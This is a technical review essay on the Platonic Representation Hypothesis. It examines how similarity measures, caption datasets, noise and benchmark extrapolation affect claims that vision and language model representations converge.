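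The result at $\sigma = 0.1$ is weaker evidence than it seems, because this bandwidth is probably too small to give even nearest neighbors a similarity much above zero. In the Wikipedia gallery, DINOv2's nearest neighbors have an average cosine similarity of 0.80, or a squared distance of 0.40, for which the formula gives a similarity of about two billionths. The value is even smaller in OpenLLaMA, where nearest neighbors are farther away. Each item is then similar only to itself in both models, which would explain why the uncalibrated scores were close to 1 for all pairs. Such a kernel contains almost no information about neighbors, so it can't be used to tell whether two models agree on their distances.

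At $\sigma = 0.5$, the nearest neighbor in DINOv2 would have a similarity of about 0.45. Alignment was significant at this bandwidth, although the calibrated scores leveled off and then declined slightly for the largest language models. The models therefore share some information about similarity at short range, but the evidence that larger models share more of it is weak.

### Separating scale from the kind of relation

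*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that mutual kNN and CKA differ in two ways. Mutual kNN is local and compares only which items are related, whereas CKA is global and also depends on how similar they are. If the trend in one measure survives calibration and the trend in the other doesn't, either difference could be the reason.

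They therefore designed a two-by-two comparison. Mutual kNN represents local relations, and spanning-tree overlap represents global ones. (They call the latter $H_0$ skeleton overlap, a name from topology.) Each has a second version that also requires the distances to agree. In that version, a neighbor or edge that both models share no longer counts as 1 but as

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde{D}_A - \log \tilde{D}_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

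where $\tilde{D}_A$ and $\tilde{D}_B$ are the distances between the two items in the two models. Each model's distances are first divided by their own 90th percentile, so that a difference in overall scale doesn't matter. The smaller $\tau$ is, the more closely the distances have to match.

They applied all four measures to the Wikipedia pairs and 204 model pairs, using the best pair of layers and the calibration from the earlier reanalysis. In the table, the trend is the average rank correlation between language-model size and alignment within a model family.

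| Distance requirement | Weight for a 10% mismatch | Local score retained | Global score retained | Local trend | Global trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| $\tau = 1$ | 0.91 | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.39 | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| $\tau = 0.0001$ | Practically 0 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

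Without a distance requirement, alignment rose with model size on both mutual kNN and spanning-tree overlap, and every model pair scored above chance. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. You et al. conclude that relations converge both locally and globally, while distances converge much less. The results were similar when they compared cosine similarities instead of distances, used another distance measure, or replaced the images with videos.

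The fall in the retained score is not very informative by itself. Two independently trained models will rarely give a pair of items exactly the same distance, so a strict enough requirement eliminates almost any agreement. Below $\tau = 0.01$, the local score falls about eightfold each time $\tau$ shrinks tenfold, which is close to what any smooth spread of mismatches would produce. At the lenient end, $\tau = 1$, 86 percent of the score remains, which corresponds to a typical mismatch of very roughly 15 to 20 percent. That could reflect real agreement about distances, or only that most neighbors lie at similar distances in any model.

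The weakening trend is better evidence, because a rank correlation would not change if a stricter requirement only shrank all scores by the same factor. You et al. compared the decline from $\tau = 1$ to $\tau = 0.0001$ with the results of every possible reassignment of size labels within families. The decline was significant at both scales, for both language-model and vision-model size.

Even so, these results do not rule out convergence in distances. At $\tau = 0.1$, a 10 percent mismatch in distance reduces the weight by more than half, but the trend with vision-model size was still about 0.7 at both scales. Noise also weakens the trend when distances must match closely, because the score then depends on the few shared relations whose distances happen to match almost exactly.

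Noise may also explain the one clear difference between local and global results. At $\tau = 0.0001$, 90 percent of model pairs still had significant local alignment, compared with 40 percent for global alignment. A tree over 1,024 items has 1,023 edges, while the neighbor lists have 10,240 entries, so the global score depends on far fewer matches.

### How global a spanning tree is

The claim of global convergence depends on spanning-tree overlap being a global measure. You et al. argue that it is, because the tree has to connect every item, whereas neighbor lists can leave distant clusters unconnected. They acknowledge that the tree's individual edges need not be long.

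In practice, nearly all the edges are short. If 1,024 items form ten well-separated groups, only nine of the 1,023 edges run between groups. Two models could differ on all nine and still have an overlap of 0.99. The measure therefore contains very little information about how large categories are arranged, even though the word "global" suggests that it would.

*From Plato to Aristotle* makes a related objection, which starts from the fact that the tree always includes the edge between each item and its nearest neighbor. When the construction reaches this edge, the item is still unconnected because all its other edges are longer, so the construction adds it. These edges make up at least half of any tree, and they made up about 84 to 85 percent in the models the paper examined.

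For 136 pairs of a vision model and a language model, nearest-neighbor edges made up a median of 87.5 percent of the edges shared by the two models' spanning trees at the middle layers and 88.9 percent at the last layers. Spanning-tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as mutual kNN at $k = 1$, which helps explain why it correlates so closely with mutual kNN at $k = 10$.

The remaining edges, which the paper calls bridges, join clusters of nearest neighbors. The models shared more bridges than expected by chance in 93 percent of pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last layers. But it is unclear whether larger models share more bridges. In the BLOOMZ family, the trend at the last layers was 0.57, with a corrected p-value of 0.23.

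Models agree on more than nearest neighbors, even though about 88 percent of the edges they share are nearest-neighbor edges. Bridges make up about 15 percent of each tree and 11 to 12.5 percent of the shared edges, so models share a given bridge only somewhat less often than a given nearest-neighbor edge. However, there is no good evidence that agreement beyond nearest neighbors grows with model size.

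The same paper also tested whether the distances might differ because two models order them all in the same way but stretch the scale differently, as with the items at 7 and 100. Gröger and colleagues had similarly suggested, for neighbors, that training objectives change the distance scale but preserve the order. If only the scale differs, some increasing function should convert one model's distances into the other's.

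Replacing a straight-line fit between the two models' squared distances with the best-fitting increasing function explained only a further 0.04 percent of the mismatch at the middle layers and 0.12 percent at the last layers. The models therefore disagree about the order of distances, not just their scale. Because the fit used a single function for all distances, the scale could still vary from one region of a representation to another.

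### Nearly aligned or half aligned

Koepke and colleagues applied several similarity measures to the validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 labeled classes. They compared DINOv2-base, which processed the photographs, with 12 language models, which processed detailed descriptions of the photographs. They then related the scores to the vision ceiling, which is the similarity score between two vision models.

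| Measure | Share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA between class averages | about 84% |
| RSA within classes | 77–85% |
| RSA over all pairs | 51–58% |

Vision and language models are nearly as similar as two vision models when measured by CKA, but only about half as similar when measured by RSA over all pairs.

The difference comes from how the measures weight what the models share. Principal component analysis splits a centered kernel into eigenmodes, which are independent patterns of variation across the items. Let $\lambda_a$ be the variance along pattern $u_a$ in one model, and $\mu_b$ the variance along pattern $v_b$ in the other. Then

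$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{a,b} \lambda_a \mu_b \,(u_a \cdot v_b)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_a \lambda_a^2 \,\sum_b \mu_b^2}}.$$

If one shared pattern has a tenth of the variance of another in both models, it contributes only a hundredth as much to the CKA score. A few high-variance patterns can therefore determine most of the score. On ImageNet, three eigenmodes accounted for 80 percent of the CKA weight.

RSA uses only ranks, so a tiny difference between two distances can matter as much as a large one. In the example with birds and vehicles, the swaps change the rank of 10 of the 15 distances, but they have a negligible effect on CKA because they are so small compared with a gap of about 100. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest eigenmodes of each model, RSA between vision and language was 0.75, its highest value. It fell to 0.55 as they added the rest.

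They conclude that the two modalities share a coarse layout but arrange the details differently. They argue that the weaker eigenmodes are not just noise, partly because each model's agreement with its own full representation keeps rising as these eigenmodes are added. That argument is weak, since adding back the missing parts of a representation would raise this agreement even if they were noise. Better evidence is that agreement between models of the same modality stayed about level as the eigenmodes were added. Six language models from different families also ordered the items within a class almost identically, with an RSA of 0.94 to 0.98. Models of the same modality therefore share fine structure that models of the other modality match less well.

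Agreement within classes reached 77 to 85 percent of its ceiling, well above the 51 to 58 percent for all pairs, so the results do not simply get worse as the detail gets finer. With 1,000 classes of equal size, more than 99.9 percent of all pairs consist of photographs from different classes. The figure for all pairs, which is the lowest, therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons such as whether a particular dog is farther from a particular teapot than from a particular bus. Huh and colleagues considered these comparisons unimportant when they gave up CKA. By their reasoning, agreement within classes deserves more weight, although a percentage can also be high because its ceiling is low.

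The choice of ceiling also matters. The RSA of 0.55 for the full representations is 58 percent of the 0.95 score for two vision models from the same family, but 67 percent of the 0.82 score for DINOv2 and DINOv3. The second comparison is fairer to the hypothesis because models from one family share much of their design and training.

The weaker eigenmodes may also contain more shared structure than RSA indicates. On the Wikipedia pairs, Herbst and colleagues needed about 100 dimensions of the language representation, rather than three, to preserve most of its neighbor overlap with vision models. This does not directly contradict the ImageNet analysis, which used different data and models. The weaker eigenmodes could make an item's closest neighbors more similar across two models while making the order of distances between unrelated items less similar.

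## What image-caption datasets put into the result and leave out

The evidence on alignment between vision and language models comes almost entirely from captioned images, and much of it from the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. You et al. still used them for their main comparison in September 2026.

People write captions to state what an image shows, so a captioned dataset consists mostly of content that both modalities can express. The captions contain few arguments, negations or abstract claims, although these are common in the text language models learn from. They also omit visual details such as the exact folds of a curtain. A score on captioned images therefore measures agreement only about scenes that are easy to put into words.

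### How the choice of pairs raises or lowers a score

Captions tend to name objects, and much of the measured alignment seems to depend on those objects. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, altered 1,000 COCO photographs and their captions to see which changes affected alignment. They fitted a linear map to predict one model's vectors from the other's, and measured alignment as the correlation between predicted and actual vectors on images left out of the fitting.

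Turning the photographs gray or rotating them by 15 degrees did not lower alignment between DINOv2 and the main language models. Erasing the background lowered it, and erasing the foreground objects lowered it more. Cutting the captions down to their nouns lowered alignment only moderately when the language model's vectors were predicted from the vision model's, and not significantly in the other direction. Scrambling the words of the full caption lowered alignment more than keeping only the nouns, so word order also matters, or at least language models represent jumbled text poorly.

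The way a dataset groups its items can also produce a high score. In *Dynamic Reflections*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) tested models on 180 synthetic videos with captions such as "A red circle appears after a blue circle." Each video belongs to a set of four with the same shapes and colors, so it has three obvious neighbors. With $k = 3$, many models reached nearly perfect alignment. With $k = 1$ or 2, their scores differed widely, because language models tended to rank first the caption with the same words in a different order, even though it described the opposite sequence of events.

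Koepke and colleagues found a similar effect on ImageNet. With one photograph per class, pairs of vision models shared 48 to 68 percent of their nearest neighbors. With twenty per class, the same models shared 73 to 82 percent, because photographs of the same class filled the neighbor lists.

Wikipedia captions can have the opposite effect. Many of them identify the subject of a picture without describing it. "Town hall" alone appears 2,361 times in the English data, and a language model can't distinguish those buildings from the caption. Such captions also reduce agreement between language models. On the original captions of WIT-1024, two language models from different families had an RSA of 0.75, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for pairs of language models on captions that Gemini wrote for the same images. Both language models had the same text, so the drop must come from the captions giving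 less stable representations, not from missing visual detail.

### Three tests of caption detail

In their original paper, Huh and colleagues ran a preliminary test of whether caption detail affects alignment. They had the language model LLaMA3-8B-Instruct summarize the very long photograph descriptions in the Densely Captioned Images dataset to several lengths. Longer summaries gave higher alignment, averaged over all the vision and language models. They suggest that a detailed caption comes closer to fitting only one image.

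Longer captions carry more information, but they could also raise the score partly by making the language model's vectors steadier. The 2024 protocol averages the vectors of all the words in a caption, and an average over fifty words depends less on any one odd word than an average over five.

Koepke and colleagues extended the test to much longer text. Gemini wrote seven descriptions of each photograph in ImageNet's validation set, ranging from a single sentence of fewer than 15 words to a text of at least 1,000. Alignment between DINOv2 and 12 language models rose with length until somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On WIT-1024, RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, and both leveled off at about 250 words. The scores stayed below those of same-modality pairs. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from how the two kinds of model organize information,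 because richer captions would have closed a gap caused by missing description.

This conclusion depends on the language model's average vector retaining the extra detail. In a 1,000-word description, a 15-word sentence about a dog's collar makes up only 1.5 percent of the average, so dilution could partly explain the plateau. The averages probably hadn't become mostly noise, because language models continued to agree with one another at every description length. But two models could also agree if both their averages had lost the detail about the collar. Comparing vectors for individual sentences with parts of the image would better test whether the models themselves lack the shared detail.

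In November 2026, Herbst and colleagues had Qwen3-8B shorten DOCCI's long human-written descriptions to about 75, 50, 25 and 10 percent of their length. Alignment fell as the captions got shorter, but better language models tended to score higher even with the shortest captions.

The shortest captions were less sparse than "10 percent" suggests. In the published example, the original caption has 177 words and the "10 percent" version has 35, or about 20 percent. The shorter version still mentions the teddy bear, wooden floor, dresser, hat, bow, paddle and cube game. It omits mostly secondary detail, such as the color of the paws and the molding on the wall. If this example is typical, the experiment shows that alignment survives the loss of fine detail, but it doesn't test captions that fail to describe the picture.

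On WIT-1024, Koepke and colleagues report lower alignment with the original Wikipedia captions than with Gemini captions of any length, including single sentences. A short caption that describes the image therefore gives higher alignment than one that only names its subject. Herbst and colleagues similarly conclude that captions need to be clean and visually informative rather than long.

### What model-written captions add

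Models wrote or rewrote the captions in all three tests, but only Gemini had access to the images. LLaMA3 and Qwen3 shortened existing text, so they had no new visual information to add. Gemini was trained on images and text together, which affects the details its descriptions include. Human captioners also look at the picture first, so Gemini's use of the images doesn't make the resulting alignment spurious. But its descriptions may favor the features that are easiest to match between images and text, which would raise the score.

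Gemini's captions are also unusually uniform. The prompt asked for objects, people, animals, colors, textures, spatial relationships, background, lighting and mood. If every caption covers the same kinds of content in a similar style, two captions will differ mainly because their images differ. Wikipedia captions also differ in the kind of information they give, such as a date, a place name or the photographer's position.

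Two experiments suggest that rewording alone can raise alignment. Zhu et al. had Gemini 2.5 Pro split each long caption in a video dataset into ten short ones. Together, the ten aligned better with the videos than the original caption did. He et al. gave Gemini the five human captions of each COCO photograph and asked for ten more with the same meaning but different wording. Alignment kept rising as they averaged in more paraphrases, up to about ten captions in total. The new captions added little or no information, so they probably helped by reducing the influence of any particular wording.

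This weakens the inference from the 2024 test. Some of the gain from longer captions may come from more information about the image, but some probably comes from a steadier estimate of the same information. This supports the view that part of the low score in 2024 was noise, at least on the language side.

### The one-to-one assumption

The convergence proof in the 2024 paper requires each event to have exactly one image and one text. It fails once two events have the same caption. Suppose that the caption "a bridge" covers a bridge by day, $z_1$, and a bridge by night, $z_2$, and that a third event $z'$ is a fireworks display. Let $r_1$ be how much more often $z_1$ and $z'$ occur together than they would by chance, and let $r_2$ be the same for $z_2$. The corresponding ratio for the caption is their weighted average:

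$$r_{\text{caption}} = \frac{P(z_1)\,r_1 + P(z_2)\,r_2}{P(z_1) + P(z_2)}.$$

If the two bridge scenes are equally common, with $r_1 = 0.2$ and $r_2 = 3.8$, the caption's ratio is 2. The kernels contain the logarithms of these ratios, so the image kernel has two entries, −1.6 and 1.3, where the text kernel has one, 0.7. Even perfect learners with unlimited data would have kernels that differ by more than a constant shift.

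The assumption comes closer to holding in some domains, such as color. In a small study, Huh and colleagues arranged colors in two ways, using how often pixel colors occur near each other in photographs and how language models represent 20 color words. Both arrangements roughly matched the one people perceive, with similar colors close together. Color words match small regions of color fairly well, so the study supports the theory where its assumption is nearly true. It does little to show that the same convergence occurs for whole scenes, because a caption can match countless photographs.

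A later theorem replaces the assumption with a condition on training. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves it for joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. Such models, trained separately on different modalities, learn the same representation up to a rotation if each training pair consists of two observations of one scene. Otherwise, the theorem only limits how far apart the representations can be.

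They also show that next-token prediction, the usual training method for language models, is a special case with poor pairs, because its views are parts of a single document. A text model with 109 million parameters, trained on better pairs, aligned with DINOv2 more closely than any language model they tested, including one with 72 billion parameters. The result makes it more plausible that researchers can build a common representation. It gives less support to the claim that ordinary language models are approaching one by themselves, because the full guarantee doesn't apply to their training. Pairing texts by scene also shows the model which descriptions belong to the same scene, information that ordinary text doesn't contain.

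### Many captions for one image

Koepke and colleagues tested how the scores change when the data are not one-to-one. They used CycleReward, a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. Starting from one-to-one pairs, they added the extra captions or images to the gallery as separate items and kept the queries fixed. A caption that belongs to several images would appear several times, so they removed duplicate vectors before looking for neighbors.

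| What they added | Mutual kNN, $k = 10$ | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, from 1 to 12 per prompt | 0.119 → 0.012 | 0.63–0.66 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Captions, from 1 to 11 per image | 0.110 → 0.008 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.37–0.40 |

Mutual kNN fell by about 90 percent or more, while CKA and RSA stayed within narrow ranges.

Most of the fall comes from how the ten places in each neighbor list are filled. With 12 images per prompt, every image has 11 siblings from the same prompt. If a vision model ranks these siblings as the most similar images, they take all ten places. The language model has only one vector for the shared prompt, and that vector is excluded because it is the query, so its ten neighbors must come from other prompts. The overlap is then zero, even if both models rank the other prompts in the same order. With 11 captions per image, each caption has ten siblings, just enough to fill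 the list.

The same decline appears in real data. Before duplicates were removed, 24.6 percent of the images in the Wikipedia data had more than one caption, and 7.1 percent of the captions belonged to more than one image. Two sets were selected, one of 4,975 captions with five images each and one of 4,975 images with five captions each. Mutual kNN fell in both sets as the number of matches per item rose from one to five.

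Koepke and colleagues treat this as a limit of the measure because CKA and RSA did not fall. Their conclusion is right, but the stable scores are weak evidence for it. With 1,000 prompts and 12 images per prompt, only 11 of the 11,999 other images share a given image's prompt, which is less than 0.1 percent. CKA and RSA depend almost entirely on the remaining pairs, so they would barely change however the models treated images from the same prompt. The stronger reason is that one text vector cannot distinguish 12 images, so the data cannot show whether the models agree about the differences among them.

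In its abstract, the paper lists the decline among the reasons to doubt the evidence for convergence, but in its discussion it calls the decline a limitation of the protocol. The description in the discussion is more accurate. One-to-one data do favor high mutual kNN scores, but the decline on other data is not evidence that the models are misaligned.

### Combining captions, images and frames

Datasets with several captions per image can raise alignment if researchers combine the captions instead of treating them as separate items. In a short conference paper, *Many-to-Many, Yet Convergent* (2025), He, Trott and Khosla criticized the reliance on one-to-one pairs and found higher alignment when they averaged the vectors of several captions for one image.

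In the longer study, He and colleagues averaged the vectors of up to 15 captions per photograph. They also generated up to 15 images per caption with Stable Diffusion, and the benefit of averaging these leveled off at about seven images. When they shuffled the images and captions, alignment stayed near zero however many vectors they averaged. The gain therefore depends on correct pairing, not on averaging alone.

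He and colleagues suggest that averaging removes noise specific to one modality and leaves a shared core of meaning. But averaging also removes real information. Several generated images of "a dog on a sofa" all show a dog and a sofa, but the breed, the lamp and the wall color vary, so their average mostly retains what the caption specified. A higher score after averaging thus shows that the models agree about the content of the caption, and the other details of each image no longer lower the score.

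Zhu and colleagues instead joined the captions into one long text. They used 1,024 videos from VATEX, a dataset in which each video has ten captions of about 15 words, each by a different person. Going from one caption to ten raised mutual kNN by 60 percent on average. Using more video frames also raised the score, especially for VideoMAEv2, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of videos. The highest scores came close to 0.4 without any change to the models.

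They summarized the results with a curve that levels off:

$$\text{score} = S_\infty - \left(C_f\, n_f^{-\alpha} + C_c\, n_c^{-\beta}\right).$$

Here $n_f$ is the number of frames, $n_c$ the number of captions, and $S_\infty$ the score the curve approaches with unlimited data. The other constants describe how much the score drops with few frames or captions and how quickly that drop shrinks as more are added. For DINOv2 with a single frame, the fitted curve gives a score of 0.19 with one caption and 0.31 with ten. Its limit is 0.37, compared with 0.41 for VideoMAEv2.

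Zhu and colleagues present this as a partial answer to how 0.16 should be interpreted, and attribute much of the low alignment in earlier work to poor test data. The size of the gain supports their view. However, they extrapolated the limits from at most ten captions, and the limits are still below the roughly 0.5 that same-modality pairs reach on photographs.

The fitted curve also agrees with the plateau on ImageNet. Ten VATEX captions total about 150 words, and the curve for DINOv2 predicts that adding more would yield a further gain of only about 0.005. The paraphrase experiment also leveled off at about ten captions, or roughly 100 to 150 words. Gains therefore diminished at around 100 to 250 words in three studies with different images, measures and ways of combining text. This makes it less likely that the plateau is specific to Gemini's long descriptions, although all three studies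 represented the text with some kind of average.

### Images on which vision models agree

The choice of images matters as much as the choice of captions. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) looked for images in WIT-1024 that different vision models represent similarly. They rotated the representations from four large vision models to match one another as closely as possible, then averaged them into a consensus. For each image, they measured how far each model's vector lay from the consensus. A small average distance means the models represent that image similarly.

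One test compared the images on which vision models agreed most, those on which they agreed least, and a random selection. For all four vision models, alignment with language models, measured by CKNNA with $k = 10$, was up to twice as high on the images with the most agreement. In a second test, removing the 25 percent of images with the least agreement raised alignment for every pairing of the four vision models with 12 language models. Removing the 25 percent with the most agreement lowered it. Both removals left 768 images, so the size of the gallery can't explain the difference.

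Language may have influenced which images the models were counted as agreeing on, because two of the four models that defined the consensus, CLIP and a version of CLIP with additional ImageNet training, had learned from captions. Across images, a consensus of three models predicted the fourth model's distance from it with correlations ranging from 0.21 for DINOv2 to 0.43 for CLIP. Agreement is thus partly a property of the image, but much of it depends on which models define the consensus. An image whose vector lies near the average in every model can also be close to the consensus, even if the models disagree on its details.

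The paper leaves open which features of an image produce agreement. A clear view of one familiar object is an obvious candidate because it gives both vision models and caption writers few choices. If so, a dataset of such photographs would show higher alignment than a random sample of the world's images.

Selecting image-caption pairs by how well they match has a similar effect. A study by He and colleagues used Pick-a-Pic, in which people choose the better of two images generated from the same prompt. The preferred images aligned more closely with the prompts for every pair of models. Among the human captions for COCO photographs, those that CLIP rated as better matches also gave higher alignment. They interpret these results as agreement about fine distinctions in meaning. A simpler explanation is that the rejected images and lower-rated captions were worse matches, which lowers the score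 in the same way as a poor Wikipedia caption. Some datasets already include this kind of selection. LAION-400M, for instance, contains only web images and captions that passed a CLIP filter.

### Language in the training of vision models

Alignment could also arise because vision models have learned from language. CLIP's training on captions may lead it to emphasize whatever captions tend to mention. Language also influences classifiers, though less strongly, since their labels are words that people chose. If all of the alignment came from captions and labels, it would show that language had shaped vision models, not that learning from pixels leads to the same representation as learning from text.

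The 2024 results rule out the strongest version of this explanation, that vision models need captions to align with language models. DINOv2 learns without captions or labels, yet it aligned with language models, and more closely with better ones. Zhu and colleagues found that VideoMAEv2, which was trained without text, had the highest alignment on VATEX. However, DINOv2 is not completely independent of human categories, because its developers selected many of its training images for their similarity to images in curated collections such as ImageNet.

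CLIP's higher alignment in 2024 probably comes partly from captions, but CLIP also differs from the other vision models in its training images and objective. Comparing CLIP before and after additional training on ImageNet classification is cleaner, and the additional training lowered its alignment. The drop fits the idea that captions gave CLIP an advantage, which training on single-word categories partly removed. But training on a narrower task can also remove visual information unrelated to captions.

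Training with labels has no consistent effect on how closely vision models align with language models. He et al. compared three vision models of the same size trained on the same ImageNet photographs. AugReg, which uses labels, aligned more closely with language models than DINO, which doesn't, but also more closely than DeiT, which does. A version of AugReg trained on more images and many more categories aligned less closely than the original, while DINOv2, trained on far more images than DINO and still without labels, aligned more closely than DINO. He et al. say that their comparison cannot separate the effects of the objective and the data.

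### Captions that language models may have seen

Wikipedia is a common source of training text for language models, so some of them may have been trained on the WIT captions. Neither Huh and colleagues nor Koepke and colleagues report testing for this. Koepke and colleagues assume that the training data of vision and language models overlap, but they do not measure by how much. It is therefore unclear whether any overlap affected the 2024 scores.

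Memorizing a caption could make a language model's representation of it less noisy, even though memorization would not by itself give the model knowledge of what the picture looks like. Similarly, Bangachev and colleagues found closer agreement between models on common words than on rare ones. Larger models generally memorize more, so this effect could also contribute to the trend. The concern is more direct for CLIP, because its training data could include the same images with their captions.

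The newly written captions provide some indirect evidence about memorization. OpenLLaMA dates from 2023, years before Gemini wrote its descriptions of the WIT-1024 images, so it cannot have memorized them. Yet older language models aligned better with vision models on the new descriptions than on the original captions, so alignment does not require memorized captions. Memorization could still have raised the scores on the original captions. A direct test would compare Wikipedia captions written before and after each language model's training cutoff, matched for length and subject.

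## Whether rising alignment only tracks model quality

Even if alignment rises with language performance and the rise is not a measurement artifact, it could have two explanations. Language models may be converging with vision models on a common representation, or the two kinds of model may share a fixed, partial overlap that better models encode with less noise. The Platonic hypothesis needs convergence, because with a fixed overlap the models would stay different however good they became.

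### How less noise can look like convergence

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how much measurement error weakens a correlation:

$$s_{\text{observed}} = s_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_A\, r_B}.$$

Here $s_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation without noise, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reliabilities, meaning the share of each measurement's variation that is not noise. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

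| Case | True agreement | Language reliability | Vision reliability | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker language model | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Better model with less noise | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Better model with more in common | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The observed agreement rises from 0.20 to 0.27 for both better models, but only one of them has moved closer to the vision model, and the scores alone don't show which one.

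Spearman's formula suits correlation-based measures such as RSA. It does not apply directly to mutual kNN, but noise affects neighbor lists similarly. Suppose noise-free versions of the two models would share three of every ten neighbors. If each noise-free neighbor appears in the vision model's actual list with probability 0.9 and in the language model's with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.16, ignoring chance matches. Raising the language model's probability to 0.9 increases the score to 0.24, although the noise-free overlap is unchanged.

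If the overlap is fixed at 0.30, the score can approach 0.30 but never exceed it, so the gains shrink as the noise disappears. Convergence would let the score keep rising past 0.30 until the captions or the vision model limited it.

### What a correlation with benchmark scores can show

Huh and colleagues reasoned that if models are approaching a more accurate representation of reality, the better-aligned ones should do better on other tasks. They cited the relation between alignment and scores on HellaSwag and GSM8K as support.

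A less noisy model would also do better on both benchmarks, so the result fits a fixed overlap equally well. Stronger language models also tend to be larger, to have more training data, and to do better on many benchmarks at once. A correlation across such models confirms that alignment rises with quality, which both explanations imply. Adding more models or benchmarks of the same kind makes the correlation more certain but doesn't help identify its cause.

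Finding that alignment stopped rising while language models kept improving would be more informative than finding that the two rise together. It would count against continuing convergence, at least with the vision models in the comparison.

### Extending the trend to newer models

Koepke and colleagues looked for such a failure in 55 language models. Nineteen came from the 2024 study, and the other 36 were mostly newer, from families such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Falcon3. They kept the original Wikipedia pairs and mutual kNN with $k = 10$, and used four sizes of DINOv2. They added ARC Challenge (science questions), MMLU (general knowledge) and LogiQA2 (logical reasoning) to the earlier benchmarks.

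For each benchmark, they fitted a straight line to the 19 original models, predicting alignment from the benchmark score. They then applied this line to the newer models and calculated

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat{a}_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the alignment of a newer model, $\hat{a}_i$ is the line's prediction for it, and $\bar{a}$ is the average alignment of all the newer models. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction. At 0, the line does no better than guessing the average for every model, and below 0 it does worse.

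| Benchmark | 19 original models | 36 newer models | Newer models without post-training | Newer models, RSA | Newer models, CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 | −0.26 | −0.42 |
| Wikitext | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −0.63 | −0.75 |
| MMLU | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 | −0.62 | −0.49 |
| LogiQA2 | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 | −1.11 | −1.28 |
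| GSM8K | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 | −1.43 | −1.22 |

(The first three columns of figures use mutual kNN. The RSA and CKA scores are calibrated.)

The old trend partly continues on HellaSwag and Wikitext but does not hold on the four benchmarks that test knowledge and reasoning. Koepke and colleagues conclude that alignment saturates. They also note that recent models score close to the maximum on the benchmarks where the trend continues, which leaves little room to test it there.

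Post-training might have caused the failure, because many newer models had additional training to follow instructions or to reason step by step. This could raise benchmark scores without changing how a model represents a caption, or could even move its representations away from those of vision models. So the team tested 25 newer models that had only been trained to predict text. The line failed for them on every benchmark, including HellaSwag and Wikitext. It failed by more for a separate group of 20 post-trained models, but post-training can't be the whole explanation. (The result for a mixed group can be better than for either part, because the line may predict the difference between the groups even if it predicts poorly within each.)

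Alignment can still be rising when $R^2$ is negative. Suppose three newer models have alignments of 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, while the line predicts 0.16, 0.17 and 0.18. Alignment rises exactly as fast as predicted, but every prediction is 0.04 too high. The squared errors add up to 0.0048 and the squared deviations from the average add up to 0.0002, so $R^2$ is −23. A constant offset like this could arise if newer models represent captions differently for reasons unrelated to capability. The same errors also produce a lower $R^2$ when the newer models have similar alignments, because the errors are then larger relative to the differences among those alignments.

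Koepke and colleagues provide better evidence for a plateau by fitting curves to all 55 models without assuming a straight line. For both RSA and CKA, these curves flatten over the range of capability that the newer models cover. The flattening is more informative for RSA, which was clearly related to capability among the original models on Wikitext ($R^2 = 0.69$) and HellaSwag (0.60). The CKA result adds little because CKA was only weakly related to capability among those models, with an $R^2$ of at most 0.32.

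GSM8K has the worst result for the newer models, but its relation to alignment was not linear even in the 2024 study, so a straight line was a poor basis for prediction. ARC predicted alignment well among the original models ($R^2$ of 0.70), which makes it a fairer test of extrapolation, but its prediction still failed for the newer models.

Figures from Balestriero and LeCun show a similar pattern on the same Wikipedia pairs. Within the newer Qwen2.5 family, alignment with DINOv2-base still rose with size, from 0.118 for the 7B model to 0.154 for the 72B model. But Llama-3-70B, the strongest language model in the 2024 study, had already reached 0.151.

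A plateau could mean that the overlap is fixed and strong models already encode it with little noise. It could also occur if language models were still converging toward a common representation but the vision model was not. Koepke and colleagues used DINOv2 in every comparison, and a language model that keeps approaching a common representation can't keep getting closer to a fixed vision model. The plateau appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, so a small vision model is not the cause, but a limit common to the whole DINOv2 family could be. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge this and leave scaling both modalities together to future work.

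### A trend that depends on the captions and the benchmark

Herbst and colleagues replied in November 2026 that the trend does extend to newer models if the captions are good enough. They tested 21 generative language models, from BLOOMZ to recent Qwen and DeepSeek models, against DINOv3. For datasets other than WIT-1024, they averaged scores over five random samples.

| Captions | Benchmark | Correlation with alignment | p-value |
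|---|---|---|---|
| DOCCI, full length | ARC Challenge | 0.73 | 0.0002 |
| DOCCI, full length | MMLU | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, shortest summaries | MMLU | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| WIT-1024 | MMLU | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| CC3M | MMLU | 0.26 | 0.25 |

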